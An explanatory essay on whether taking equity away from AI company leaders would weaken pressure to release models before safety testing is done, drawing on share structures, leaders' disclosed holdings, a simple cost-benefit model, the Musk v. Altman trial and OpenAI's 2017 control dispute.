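# Equity and the incentives of AI company leaders: does removing it reduce the pressure to put commercial success before safety?

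## How AI company leaders are paid, and what the dispute is about

Equity is ownership of part of a company, through shares or rights to shares, and it gains value when the company does. Several leaders of the top AI companies own a great deal of it. Elon Musk's stake in SpaceX, the rocket company that took over his AI company xAI in February 2026, was worth more than $900 billion in August, according to trend.at's *Pflichtmitteilung* (2026), an Austrian report on his disclosure to the US securities regulator. Sam Altman is the chief executive of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, but owns no shares in it himself.

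These leaders decide when to train a more powerful model, how long to test it and when to sell it. They also describe the technology as dangerous. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, warned investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" when it filed to sell shares to the public in October 2026 (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*). An early release can raise the value of a leader's shares within days, while any harm from it may come later and fall mostly on other people. The dispute is about whether a leader without shares would decide differently.

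### Shares, options and vesting

A share is a unit of ownership in a company. Someone with one of a hundred shares owns 1% of the company, and less once it issues more shares. An option is a right to buy a share later at a price fixed in advance. At the end of 2025, Musk had options on 352.5 million SpaceX shares at about $8.40 each, according to SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which the company filed before its stock-market listing. In October 2025, SpaceX had valued its shares at $42.40 each. At that value, Musk would have gained about $34 per option, or about $12 billion in total. If the share price had fallen below $8.40, he could have left the options unused. An option holder gains from any rise above the fixed price but avoids most of the loss from a fall, which is one reason to treat options and shares as different incentives.

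Equity usually vests, meaning that the holder earns it in stages. Gwynne Shotwell, SpaceX's president, received options on about 3.5 million shares in October 2025. If she stays, a fifth of them vest in September 2027 and the rest vest monthly until September 2031. A company can also grant restricted shares, which the recipient forfeits if a condition isn't met, or promise shares that it delivers only once a condition is met.

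Musk's pay depends on results as well as time served. In March 2026 SpaceX granted him 302 million restricted shares, which vest in 12 steps as the company's market value rises from $1.065 trillion to $6.565 trillion. SpaceX must also complete data centres off the Earth that can deliver 100 terawatts of computing a year. Neither condition concerns AI safety.

Young companies pay in shares because they have little cash and some chance of becoming very valuable. The legal scholar Gad Weiss writes in *Aligned Structuring of AI Startups* that start-ups usually raise capital and compete with big technology firms for staff by offering the prospect of very large gains. An engineer who could earn a high salary at Google accepts a lower one at a start-up in return for shares that might multiply in value.

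Until a company lists on a stock exchange, its shares are hard to sell. When a private company raises money, investors negotiate a value for the whole company and buy new shares at a price based on that value. OpenAI reportedly raised $11 billion in November 2026 at a valuation of $1.25 trillion (Deutscher, 2026, *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation*). Some private companies also organise sale rounds, in which employees can sell existing shares to investors for cash before a listing.

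A public listing lets anyone buy a company's shares and gives those shares a new price every trading day. Tom's Hardware points out in *Anthropic files for IPO* that a listing could also let Anthropic's staff sell equity they have earned. The leader of a listed company sees investors react publicly, through the share price, to each delay or disappointing quarter. According to Dina (2026), in *Sam Altman says OpenAI will put its mission before its share price*, Altman expects OpenAI's shares to swing considerably from quarter to quarter once they trade, and has said that the company's mission will come before their price.

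### Money and votes

An ordinary share gives its owner a claim on the company's money and a vote on how to run it, but companies can separate the two. Suppose Ana owns 100 shares in a bakery that carry all the claims on its money but no votes, and Ben owns the one other share, which carries the only vote but no claim on the money. If Ben decides to sell the bakery for $2 million, Ana receives all of it and he receives nothing. If the bakery could double its profit by skipping safety checks on its ovens, only Ben could order that, and the extra profit would go to Ana.

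AI companies use both shares that carry money without votes and shares that carry votes without money. Amazon and Google hold Anthropic shares with a full claim on money but no vote, except where the law requires one. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body whose trustees may not directly hold company stock, has one Anthropic share. That share elects a majority of the board but brings in no money, according to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). Anthropic's seven founders jointly control another share that brings in no money but carries 50.1% of the vote on most other matters.

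SpaceX has two classes of shares that combine votes and money in different proportions. Class A shares carry one vote each and Class B shares carry ten, but both have the same claim on dividends. Class B holders elect just over half of the directors, and nobody can remove Musk as chief executive without a majority of the Class B vote. Musk can already vote the 302 million restricted shares from March, although he won't earn the money from them for years, if ever. If he sells a Class B share to an outsider, it becomes a one-vote share with the same claim on dividends.

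Such structures have become common. Lichtenberg cites the finance professor Jay Ritter, who found that 41% of the companies that went public in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of shares, compared with about 10% over the previous 45 years. Removing a leader's equity could therefore mean removing only the financial stake, which leaves the same person in charge with less to gain, or removing the votes as well, which may give control to shareholders who have strong financial reasons to hurry.

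### Who holds what in late 2026

The table covers the leaders who are mentioned most often in the dispute. Greg Brockman is OpenAI's president, and Mark Zuckerberg founded and runs Meta, which owns Facebook. Demis Hassabis co-founded the laboratory that became Google DeepMind and works for its parent company, Alphabet.

| Leader | Direct stake | Votes | Other pay and holdings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sam Altman (OpenAI) | None | None from shares of his own | Over $2 billion in companies that have dealt with OpenAI; a very small indirect stake in OpenAI |
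| Greg Brockman (OpenAI) | Holds OpenAI equity | No control of the board, which the OpenAI Foundation appoints | No confirmed figure |
| The seven founders of Anthropic | About 240 million shares each, or roughly 1.4% of the company | 50.1% jointly on most matters, but not the election of the board's majority | No confirmed figure |
| Elon Musk (SpaceX, including SpaceXAI) | 48.4%, counting options and restricted shares | Over 82% | Salary of $54,080 in 2025 |
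| Mark Zuckerberg (Meta) | A large founder's stake | A majority, through shares with ten votes each | Salary of $1 a year |
| Demis Hassabis (Alphabet) | No confirmed figure | No controlling vote | An employee's pay; no confirmed figure |

Altman's row depends on which holdings one counts. In *OpenAI chief Altman has over $2 billion stake in companies* (2026), Reuters reported his outside holdings (investments in other companies) from a document shown in court that May. His indirect stake in OpenAI comes through an old investment in Y Combinator, a firm that funds start-ups. Altman now says taking no direct equity was a mistake.

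Each of Anthropic's founders owns an estimated 1.4% of the company. Lichtenberg reports that each founder has about 240 million shares, and that a separate block of 846.8 million shares is about 5% of the company, which implies a total of about 17 billion shares. Each founder has pledged to give away 80% of this equity.

Musk's 48.4% overstates what he owns outright, because the roughly 6.42 billion shares it covers include options and restricted stock, according to 金融界's *SEC文件揭晓马斯克SpaceX(SPCX.US)持股家底* (2026), a Chinese account of the same disclosure. trend.at puts his share of the votes at more than 82%, and 金融界 puts it at more than 85%. Before the listing it was 85.1%, according to Axios' *Elon Musk's SpaceX IPO filing is out* (2026). Any of these shares would let Musk outvote everyone else combined. His salary is tiny compared with the value of his shares, so nearly all his financial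 reward depends on what SpaceX is worth.

Like Musk, Zuckerberg has both a large financial stake and large voting power. Meta publishes his exact holding each spring in its proxy statement, the document that a listed American company sends to shareholders before their annual meeting. US rules require companies to disclose the holdings of directors, the highest-ranking executives and anyone with more than 5% of a class of voting shares. A senior employee outside those groups can own a very valuable stake without being listed in the document.

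Hassabis differs from the other leaders because he answers to an employer. Free Press Journal's *Alphabet's AI Leadership Overhaul* (2026) reports that in August 2026 he stepped down as chief executive of Google DeepMind and became its chair and Alphabet's chief scientist. Nolan (2026), in *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role*, describes the change as part of a wider restructuring that followed delayed models and a series of departures. Whatever the reasons for his move, an employee can lose influence over a laboratory in a way that Musk cannot. Taking away an employee's stock would not remove the pressure created by that risk.

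### Nonprofit control and the public benefit corporation

A nonprofit controls OpenAI. In October 2025 it was renamed the OpenAI Foundation, and the business that builds and sells the models became OpenAI Group PBC. The Foundation then held 26% of the business and Microsoft 27%, but only the Foundation appoints the board, according to Pritchard (2026), in *Who Owns ChatGPT?*. Both percentages will have fallen if OpenAI has since issued new shares to investors. At the end of 2025 the Foundation's holding was worth about $167 billion ($140.2 billion in equity and $26.8 billion in rights to further shares), according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). The Foundation made about $41 million in grants that year. Its board members don't personally profit when its shares rise in value, but the charity relies on those gains to pay for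 everything it hopes to do, so nonprofit control weakens the personal motive for commercial success but leaves an institutional one.

OpenAI Group and Anthropic are both public benefit corporations. Directors of an ordinary company owe their duty to the company and its shareholders, but directors of a public benefit corporation must balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of people affected by the company's conduct and a stated public purpose. Anthropic's purpose is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly "for the long-term benefit of humanity". The law does not specify how much weight each interest deserves. Weiss doubts that the legal form changes much, because directors of an ordinary Delaware company may already spend money on safety if they can plausibly connect it to long-term value, and courts seldom second-guess them. He also points out that formal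 control is not the only influence on a company, since it depends on whoever supplies its capital, computing power and expertise. The legal form therefore mainly protects leaders who already want to be careful, and gives other leaders little incentive to be.

### What "commercial success before safety" looks like

Nobody outside a company can see a leader's motives, so the dispute has to be about leaders' decisions, and release dates are the most visible of these. Suppose a risk evaluator, an employee whose job includes judging whether a model is safe to train further or release, asks for another month, but the leader releases the model on the planned day because a rival is about to launch. That leader has put commercial success before safety. The release date alone would not show this, since a model can come out early because it was ready.

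The number of weeks evaluators have with the finished model, and whether a bad result can still stop the launch, are more direct measures of how leaders weigh safety against commercial success. Staff and computing power for safety work are harder to fake than a statement of principle. A chip running safety experiments can't also serve a paying customer or train the next model, so the share of chips a leader sets aside for safety reflects how much commercial use the company has given up. But companies seldom publish that share, and safety research is hard to separate from ordinary product improvement.

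Delays are uncertain evidence of restraint. *Sam Altman says OpenAI won't go public in 2026* (Revell, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Altman ruled out a public listing that year and said OpenAI wanted to give priority to safety and alignment, the work of making AI systems do what people intend. The decision hurt employees and investors who hoped to sell shares, but it did not delay the training or release of any model. Altman had no direct stake, so he also had less to lose from it than most chief executives would. At Google DeepMind, late models were part of the background to a shake-up, but a product can be late for reasons unrelated to caution.

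The remaining sign is support for regulation. The National's *OpenAI rules out 2026 IPO as Sam Altman flags AI safety risks* (2026) reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called on AI companies to slow the development of more powerful models, and that Altman and Musk later backed the call. Altman owns no shares in his company directly, Amodei owns a percent or two of his and has promised most of it away, and Musk owns nearly half of his. Their agreement suggests that equity does not dictate what a leader says in public. It is weak evidence of what a leader will do, because a call for everyone to slow down requires little of a company until a rule takes effect, and a rule that binds all rivals equally may not change any company's competitive position. A better test is whether a leader supports a specific law that would delay the company's own next model.

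### Four positions

Those who want leaders to hold no equity argue that a large financial stake in the company biases even a well-meaning person's judgement of risk, and that removing the stake removes the bias. Sceptics reply that leaders also gain power, status and a say over the future by moving fast, so a leader without shares would hurry just as much. Defenders of equity think that an owner has good reason to protect the company from disaster, and that people find it easier to understand and trust a leader with an ordinary financial motive than one who claims to have none. Others think the leader's pay matters little, because employees with shares to sell, investors awaiting a return and suppliers of computing power would push for speed whoever was in charge.

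## The case for leaders holding no equity

A leader who owns a large stake in an AI company personally loses money when caution lowers the company's value. If delaying a model's release takes 1% off that value, someone with a $30 billion stake loses $300 million. If the leader releases the model on schedule and a criminal uses it to shut down a hospital's computers, most of the harm falls on people who own no shares.

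Those who want leaders to hold no equity also argue that equity biases judgement. Nobody can measure exactly how dangerous a new model is, so whoever sets the release date has to interpret test results that fit more than one conclusion. Someone who stands to gain $300 million if the results are reassuring will tend to read them that way, and may sincerely believe that reading.

American law applies this reasoning to some other powerful people. Federal judges must step aside from a case if they own even one share in a company that is a party to it, even if nobody shows that the share would change their ruling. Fortune (2026) reports that board members of tax-exempt charities can't take a share of the earnings, and that when a charity owns a business, investors in it usually can't sit on the board because of the conflict of interest.

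### How money can bias an honest person

Holden Karnofsky's career shows how hard such a conflict is to manage, even for someone who discloses it. In February 2023, while running Open Philanthropy, a large grant-making organisation, he announced that he would take leave to work on AI safety standards under which companies would agree not to build or release systems that posed too much risk. He had already disclosed that his wife owned equity in both OpenAI and Anthropic. In a comment on the announcement, a reader called Ofer asked how he would handle this conflict of interest. Ofer thought such conflicts could easily influence decisions about regulating AI companies, "mostly via biases and self-deception, rather than via conscious reasoning".

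In *Taking a leave of absence from Open Philanthropy*, Karnofsky (2023) wrote that his wife was Anthropic's president and co-founder. She had made a pledge, not legally binding, to donate 80% of her Anthropic equity, but had pledged none of her OpenAI equity. He regularly opened meetings by mentioning the conflict, and thought he might have to limit himself to giving advice or give up work on standards. He also expected much of the advice on standards to come from AI company employees. He wrote that their conflict was more direct than his, but that it would be unreasonable to exclude them from the discussion.

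In 2024 Karnofsky moved to the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a foreign-policy think tank. A reader guessed that he was among the ten or so people who would lose the most money if AI development paused, and asked whether he would sell the equity. He replied in *Joining the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace* that he had "a significant conflict of interest that isn't going away". The equity belonged to his wife and carried important voting rights. He thought selling it would make little difference to his position, because he could not claim to be impartial while married to the company's president. He also said that he would pause AI development worldwide if the choice were his, and that the measures he supported would tend to lower the equity's value.

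Mathews and Goldman (2025) report that Holden Karnofsky joined Anthropic in January 2025 to help design its safety strategy. His wife's role made it impossible for people to see him as independent wherever he worked, according to the introduction to *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, an interview by the careers charity 80,000 Hours.

Karnofsky's openness let other people discount his advice, but they could not know by how much. His own account cannot settle whether the money influenced him. He argued for policies that would cost his family money, which is some evidence that a person can resist a financial interest. But someone with the kind of bias that Ofer described would not notice it, so a sincere denial is weak evidence that the bias is absent. This is also a problem for the case against equity. If neither a denial nor a cautious public statement can count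 against the claim of bias, only a comparison of decisions can test that claim.

### A simple model of an early release

A short formula helps to show when a stake would change a decision. It is only an illustration, and nobody has measured the weights in it. Suppose a leader can release a model now or wait for more tests. The leader releases it early if

*sV* + *B* > *cH*

where:

- *s* is the leader's share of the company;
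- *V* is the amount by which releasing early, rather than waiting, raises the company's value;
- *B* is what the added power and status are worth to the leader, in dollars;
- *H* is the expected harm to other people from releasing early, meaning the size of the possible harm multiplied by its probability;
- *c* is the weight that the leader gives to that harm. At *c* = 1, a dollar of harm to a stranger matters as much to the leader as losing a dollar. At *c* = 0.01, it matters as much as losing a cent.

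Suppose a leader owns 3.5% of a company worth $852 billion, a stake of about $30 billion. Releasing a model early would add $17 billion, or about 2%, to the company's value. It would also create a one-in-twenty chance of $1 trillion in harm, so *H* is $50 billion. If *c* is 0.01 and *B* is zero, the leader gains 3.5% of $17 billion, or about $0.6 billion. This exceeds the weighted harm, which is 1% of $50 billion, or $0.5 billion, so the leader releases the model. Without the shares, the leader would gain nothing and would wait. Waiting is better for everyone taken together, because the early release creates $17 billion for shareholders and an expected loss of $50 billion for other people.

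The leader would wait with any stake below about 2.9%, so it need not fall to zero. A leader who owned half the company, roughly Musk's position at SpaceX, would gain $8.5 billion from the same release and would wait only if the expected harm exceeded $850 billion.

Even with a 3.5% stake, the leader in the example waits once the expected harm passes about $60 billion. Equity would then affect decisions about moderate risks but not the largest ones, provided that the leader estimates the harm correctly. A biased estimate can change the decision of even a more conscientious leader, whose *c* is 0.02. If this leader accurately estimates the harm at $50 billion, the weighted harm is $1 billion and the leader waits. If the stake biases the estimate down to $25 billion, the weighted harm is $0.5 billion and the leader releases the model, believing that the decision took full account of the harm.

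The formula makes simplifications that affect the result. It treats all dollars alike, but another $0.6 billion probably matters less to someone who already has $30 billion than to someone who has nothing, so equity gives the very rich a weaker incentive than the formula implies. *H* has to be the harm minus the benefits to users, or a leader without shares would refuse every release that carried any risk. *V* should include the damage that an accident would do to the company, as defenders of equity stress. The example also assumes that *B* is zero. If power and status were worth more than $0.5 billion to the leader, taking away the shares would not stop the release.

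### Greg Brockman's stake

The example's 3.5% matches the stake held by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, whose finances became public in court. In 2017, two years after he helped found OpenAI as a nonprofit, he wrote in his private journal, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" On 4 May 2026 he testified that his stake was worth almost $30 billion, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s Lawyer Pushes OpenAI’s Brockman to Give Back $29 Billion* (2026). Associated Press' *OpenAI president discloses his stake in the company is worth $30B* (2026) reports that he had invested none of his own money in the company. He also never made the $100,000 donation he had promised the nonprofit when it started.

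That last detail comes from WIRED's *Greg Brockman Defends $30B OpenAI Stake*, which gives a wider range for the stake, from more than $20 billion to perhaps $30 billion. Brockman also testified that he had invested in Cerebras, CoreWeave and Helion Energy, which all signed major partnerships with OpenAI. Even if he gave up every OpenAI share, he could still profit from OpenAI's growth through those investments, so a rule against equity would have to cover them as well.

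Steven Molo, a lawyer for Musk, asked Brockman why he had not given $29 billion to the nonprofit and kept the $1 billion he had once wondered about. Brockman replied that he and others had built the company with "blood, sweat and tears" after Musk left. "Compensation was certainly secondary to the mission," he said, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI President Greg Brockman grilled about his $30B personal stake* (2026). He added that he received the stake well before ChatGPT existed, when nothing suggested that OpenAI would ever succeed financially.

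The journal line is good evidence that Brockman thought about personal wealth while he and his colleagues were deciding what kind of organisation OpenAI should be, but other entries make his motives less clear. OpenAI published longer extracts in *The truth Elon left out* (2026), its reply to Musk's use of the journal. In November 2017 Brockman's first choice was a for-profit company with a suitable control structure, his second was a nonprofit with plenty of funding, and his third was leaving to start something new.

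His first choice fits either motive, because a for-profit company could raise money for computing power and also give its founders shares. His second choice fits the mission better, because a nonprofit has no shares to give. OpenAI chose these extracts to defend itself in a lawsuit, and they leave out the line about $1 billion. Musk's lawyers also chose their extracts selectively, to attack OpenAI.

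Brockman's point about timing answers only part of the case against equity. If his stake looked almost worthless when he received it, greed is a less likely explanation for OpenAI's change of structure. But the case is mainly about the decisions leaders make once their shares are valuable, and by 2026 Brockman had a great deal to lose from a delay, whatever he had expected at the start.

### What *Musk v. Altman* decided

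Brockman was testifying in a lawsuit that Musk filed in 2024 against OpenAI, Altman and Brockman. Musk, who gave OpenAI $38 million in its early years, accused the two men of breach of charitable trust (misusing assets that donors gave for a charitable purpose) and unjust enrichment (keeping a gain that rightly belongs to someone else). OpenAI answered that nobody had promised to keep it a nonprofit forever, and that Musk sued because he could not have sole control of it, according to Associated Press' *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026).

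Musk asked for $150 billion in damages, payable to a charitable trust, and for the court to undo OpenAI's for-profit structure (Goldman, 2026, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*). He also wanted Altman off the board, and accused Microsoft of helping OpenAI to breach the trust. After a three-week trial in Oakland, California, nine jurors took two hours to decide that he had missed the three-year deadline for suing. The jury was only advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted its finding on 18 May 2026 and dismissed the claims, including the one against Microsoft.

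The Decoder (2026) reports that the jurors answered only the questions about the deadline for suing on the verdict form. Gonzalez Rogers had earlier refused to end the case on that ground. According to the legal newspaper Daily Journal, Musk had presented a different timeline, under which he had sued in time. The jurors therefore had to settle a dispute about dates, and they never decided whether anyone had betrayed a charity.

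Both sides still drew larger conclusions. OpenAI's lawyer William Savitt said that the jury had found Musk's stories to be "just that: stories, not facts". Musk called the outcome a "calendar technicality", insisted that Altman and Brockman had enriched themselves by stealing a charity, and said he would appeal, according to the Washington Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI*. The verdict supports neither conclusion. Even a ruling on Musk's accusations would have left the safety question open, because a court could decide whether Brockman's wealth belonged to a charity without deciding whether it had affected his judgement or whether he had ever cut short a safety test.

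### The rules that companies accepted

OpenAI's founders accepted part of the argument against equity long before the trial. In its 2018 charter, a statement of principles, OpenAI promised always to act to "minimize conflicts of interest among our employees and stakeholders" that could get in the way of benefiting everyone.

The promise became more specific when OpenAI set up a for-profit arm, OpenAI LP, in which investors and employees could hold stakes. OpenAI (2019) announced that only a minority of the nonprofit's board members could hold stakes at any one time, and that only members without stakes could vote on decisions where the interests of investors and employees might conflict with the mission. This recusal rule covered decisions about payouts to investors and employees. Brockman wrote the announcement with Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, so he helped present a rule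 that would exclude him from some votes if he held a stake.

OpenAI also capped returns, at 100 times the investment for the first investors, and anything above the cap went to the nonprofit. Weiss doubts that caps restrain the profit motive much, because owners can also make money through business deals between the start-up and other companies they are connected to. He adds that a cap can discourage caution, because stricter safety standards may cost money now and make the company more valuable later, and an owner who can't share in the later gain has less reason to pay for them. This objection applies to leaders who keep a limited stake, but not to those who hold none.

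The voting rule had gaps too. It restricted board votes but did not stop executives with shares from running the company. Brockman was both the board's chairman and OpenAI's chief technology officer. The announcement also mentions only board members' own stakes, not their families'. Karnofsky was one of the five 2019 board members who did not work for the company. His wife worked at OpenAI for a time and owned equity in it by 2023. Under a rule that counts only direct stakes, a board member can qualify as disinterested even if their household has a great deal to gain.

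OpenAI replaced these rules when it restructured in October 2025. The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who oversee charities, demanded 20 concessions before they agreed not to object. *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025), by Not For Private Gain, a campaign that opposed the original plan, describes the main ones. Most directors of the business must be independent, with no interest that could compromise their judgement. On safety and security issues, directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' profits. A committee of the nonprofit's board can stop the release of a model.

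These rules allow OpenAI's leaders to own shares but require its directors to ignore shareholders' interests in certain decisions. This duty may deter a director from knowingly trading safety for money, but it offers less protection against self-deception, because a biased director can believe that an early release serves the mission. The Not For Private Gain campaign also worries that the board itself decides who counts as independent, and that some directors have ties to OpenAI through other organisations. The nonprofit is entitled to extra shares if OpenAI's share value rises at least tenfold within 15 years, and the campaign fears that this reward could bias the safety committee towards speed.

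OpenAI has said less about conflicts of interest since then. Desmarais (2026), in *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here’s what’s changing*, compares the charter with Altman's *Our principles* (2026), which the company published in April 2026. The new document does not repeat the charter's promise to minimise conflicts. That promise remains in the charter, which the attorneys general required the business to adopt. However, Not For Private Gain point out that another of the charter's promises, to stop competing with a safer project that is close to success, would legally bind the business only if it were in the certificate of incorporation, the company's founding document.

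Anthropic limits stockholding by the trustees of its Long-Term Benefit Trust for similar reasons, and some reformers would apply the same reasoning to risk evaluators by paying them in cash. Both companies have therefore put the tightest financial limits on the people who oversee the leaders, while the leaders may own shares.

Relying on outside overseers alone has a drawback, which Weiss describes as a difference between conflict of interest and competence. A company can make an unsafe decision because its leaders want money or because nobody notices the danger. Outside overseers may have less reason to ignore a problem, but they usually know less about the technology than the people who build it. Removing the leader's own equity would reduce the conflict of interest without handing the decision to someone less informed.

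### From a motive to a decision

None of this evidence shows that a leader's shares changed a safety decision. Brockman's journal and testimony show that he thought about wealth and later acquired it, but not that he released a model too early or that he would have waited without the stake. Stronger evidence would be a case where risk evaluators asked for more time, a leader with shares refused, and colleagues who had the same information but no shares wanted to wait. A record of many such cases would be better still, because one disagreement could easily have another cause.

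Even a consistent difference between shareholders and other people would be hard to interpret. Someone who expects AI to go well is more likely to start an AI company and to accept shares as pay, so the optimism may come before the equity. Comparing the same leader's decisions before and after a large sale of shares would partly solve this problem, but the technology, the competition and the company's need for money would probably change over the same period.

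Supporters of a ban can reply that conflict-of-interest rules usually don't require proof of bias. A judge who owns shares in one of the parties steps aside because bias is likely enough and hard enough to detect, and because another judge can easily take the case. A chief executive can't step aside from every decision about what to train and when to release it. The nearest equivalent is giving up the shares, but that is a much larger demand, and it makes sense as a precaution only if a leader without shares would do the job at least as well.

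## The case that power and status push the same way

A chief executive who owns no shares still runs the company and usually still wants it to beat its rivals. If a delay lets another laboratory release the best model first, the executive loses no money on shares but may lose influence over the technology, standing among peers and the chance to be remembered for building it. Sceptics of a no-equity rule think these losses are enough to make the executive hurry anyway.

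### Four motives that need no shares

The most obvious motive is control over an important technology. The head of a leading AI company helps decide what the most capable systems will refuse to do, who can use them and what governments hear about them. Anyone who values that influence has a reason to keep the company ahead, because they would have very little of it if the company fell to tenth place.

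Executives also care about their rank among their peers. In November 2017 Musk told Greg Brockman that nobody would give OpenAI the $10 billion it hoped to raise. In a journal entry that OpenAI later published, Brockman wrote that success would show Musk "that we can outperform him even at something he's great at".

Someone who wants a place in history has a stronger reason to hurry than someone who wants rank. An executive can regain lost rank the next year, but only one company can be the first to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches people at most kinds of work.

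Finally, a leader may sincerely believe that the world will be safer if their own company develops advanced AI first. Altman held a version of this belief before OpenAI existed. Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI*, a collection of court documents, includes a May 2015 email in which he told Musk that humanity almost certainly could not be stopped from developing AI, so it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". He had no OpenAI shares to protect, although the same email proposed "startup-like compensation" for those doing the work. In a January 2018 email that OpenAI (2024) published during the lawsuit, Brockman told Musk that OpenAI was "uniquely" on course to solve safety, at least in broad strokes, within three years.

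Brockman's forecast was wrong. In September 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer (Axios, *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*).

The belief that a reckless rival will build AGI unless one's own company does so first is harder to remove than greed or vanity, because a conscientious person can hold it. Leaders who notice that they want to be famous may feel ashamed and try to resist, but leaders who hold this belief feel a duty to hurry, and cutting their pay doesn't weaken that duty. The leaders of several companies can hold the belief at once, although at most one of them can be right.

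### The release decision without shares

In the formula from the previous section, a leader releases a model early if *sV* + *B* > *cH*. Without shares, *s* is zero and the condition becomes *B* > *cH*. The leader now compares only the value of power and status with the weight they give to other people's losses.

The table adds two possible values for power and status to the earlier example, in which an early release caused $50 billion of expected harm and made a leader with a 3.5% stake about $0.6 billion richer.

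| Weight on harm (*c*) | Value of power and status (*B*) | With a 3.5% stake | Without shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | $0.3 billion | Releases ($0.9 billion against $0.5 billion) | Waits ($0.3 billion against $0.5 billion) |
| 0.01 | $0.55 billion | Releases ($1.15 billion against $0.5 billion) | Releases ($0.55 billion against $0.5 billion) |
| 0.02 | $0.3 billion | Waits ($0.9 billion against $1 billion) | Waits ($0.3 billion against $1 billion) |
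| 0.02 | $0.55 billion | Releases ($1.15 billion against $1 billion) | Waits ($0.55 billion against $1 billion) |

Removing equity changes the decision only when power and status would not outweigh the harm by themselves but would with the shares added. A leader who cares little about strangers and a great deal about winning will release the model either way. A more conscientious leader who values winning at the same $0.55 billion will release it only if they hold the shares. So people who agree that power and status matter can still disagree about whether to remove equity, depending on how conscientious they think leaders are.

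The belief that one's own company is safest works differently, because it changes *H*, the leader's estimate of the harm. Suppose that waiting creates a 60% chance that a rival launches a similar model first. The leader thinks the rival's model has a 10% chance of causing $1 trillion of harm, and their own untested model a 5% chance. The leader therefore expects $60 billion of harm from waiting and $50 billion from releasing now. Because an early release appears to reduce expected harm by $10 billion, the leader releases the model even if *s* and *B* are both zero. A higher *c* strengthens the leader's reason to release early.

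If the leader thought the rival's model was just as risky as their own untested one, the expected harm from waiting would be $30 billion, and a leader without shares or ambition would wait. The decision therefore depends on how careless the leader thinks the rival is, which the leader knows little about and has strong reasons to exaggerate. The calculation also assumes that launching first stops the rival's launch or makes it harmless. If it does neither, the early release adds its own risk to the rival's.

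### What Altman has said about his motives

Interviewers have repeatedly asked Sam Altman why he would hurry when he has no shares in OpenAI. At a conference in San Francisco in June 2023, he said that he had "enough money", which he found hard to get across to other people. He added, "I still get a lot of selfish benefit from this." He listed having an impact, being in the room for interesting conversations and having an interesting life, according to Robison's *Sam Altman says he doesn’t need equity in $27 billion OpenAI* (2023). He had wondered about taking a single share so that he would never have to answer the question again.

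Robison also quotes Paul Graham, Altman's mentor and the founder of Y Combinator, who had given the New York Times two explanations that March. The first was that many people, once they have enough money, do work that won't make them richer, and the second was that Altman "likes power".

In a Vanity Fair interview published in October 2026, the magazine's global editorial director, Mark Guiducci, asked Altman whether he did the job for power. Altman replied that this "would be closer to true", Dina reports. He called the job the most interesting and most impactful in the world, and said he wanted to leave a mark. He said he used to be very motivated by money and still liked nice things, but there was no more "stuff" that he wanted.

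Altman also called it a mistake to have taken no equity. He said most people don't think about the world that way, and that having none had become a "big trust-destroying thing", because people were more suspicious of him for giving up so much money.

In both 2023 and 2026, Altman said that more money would add little to his life and that the job's influence and interest kept him in it. He gained nothing obvious by agreeing that power was closer to the truth, so the admission is more credible than a denial would have been. But Guiducci supplied the word, and "closer to true" is well short of a full admission. A person can also want influence in order to use it carefully. In August 2026, Altman said he was worried that a few powerful companies were dominating the development of AI, according to TechRadar's *'The right approach is for people to deeply control the future'*. In September, he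 said that safety, not business pressure, must determine how fast OpenAI moves, as Fortune's *Sam Altman on the burden of leading OpenAI amid AI safety concerns* (2026) reports.

By Altman's own account in the interviews, his strongest motives never depended on shares, which supports the sceptics on that point. But the interviews don't show how large *B* is or whether it would outweigh a warning from his risk evaluators.

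### The fight over control of OpenAI in 2017

The best record of AI leaders arguing about power comes from a few weeks in 2017, when OpenAI was still a small nonprofit. Its founders had concluded that AGI would need billions of dollars of computing power, and that summer they and Musk agreed to create a for-profit company. They then had to decide who would own and run it.

Musk wanted to be chief executive and to hold between 50% and 60% of the equity. Under his plan, he would initially appoint four of the seven board members, and Altman, Brockman and Ilya Sutskever would take the other three seats. He wrote that he would "unequivocally have initial control of the company", but that this would change quickly. He expected the board to grow to 12 or 16 people, and called a 25% influence his minimum comfort level.

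In OpenAI's account from January 2026, Musk said that he needed full control because he had suffered from lacking it in the past, and that he needed $80 billion for a self-sustaining city on Mars. According to OpenAI's earlier account, he said he didn't care about equity personally. If so, he wanted the money mainly for what it would let him do, which makes it hard to separate from power. For someone with a project that size, a rule against holding equity would remove a source of influence as well as income.

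On 20 September 2017 Sutskever and Brockman sent Musk and Altman an email with the subject "Honest Thoughts". They told Musk that his plan gave him a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". He had said he didn't want such control, but he had shown them during the negotiation that it was extremely important to him. He had insisted on being chief executive, a job he said he hated, so that everyone would know who was in charge. Musk had argued that the others could always leave if he misused his power. They answered that the company would matter more than any individual once it was close to AGI, so a threat to leave would no longer restrain him.

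They also questioned Altman, saying they could not understand why the title of chief executive was so important to him, since his stated reasons had changed. They asked whether AGI was truly his main motivation and how it connected to his "political goals".

The two founders also admitted that they had let the prospect of a financial return two or three years away drive their decisions, and that this was why they had not challenged Musk's control: "we thought that our equity is good enough, so why worry?" This admission counts against the view that money is a side issue. They believed they were deciding who might rule the world's most powerful technology, yet they neglected the question for weeks because they expected to own valuable shares. But in the same email they offered to give up their equity and personal control, and to make themselves easy to fire, if that would keep Musk as a partner.

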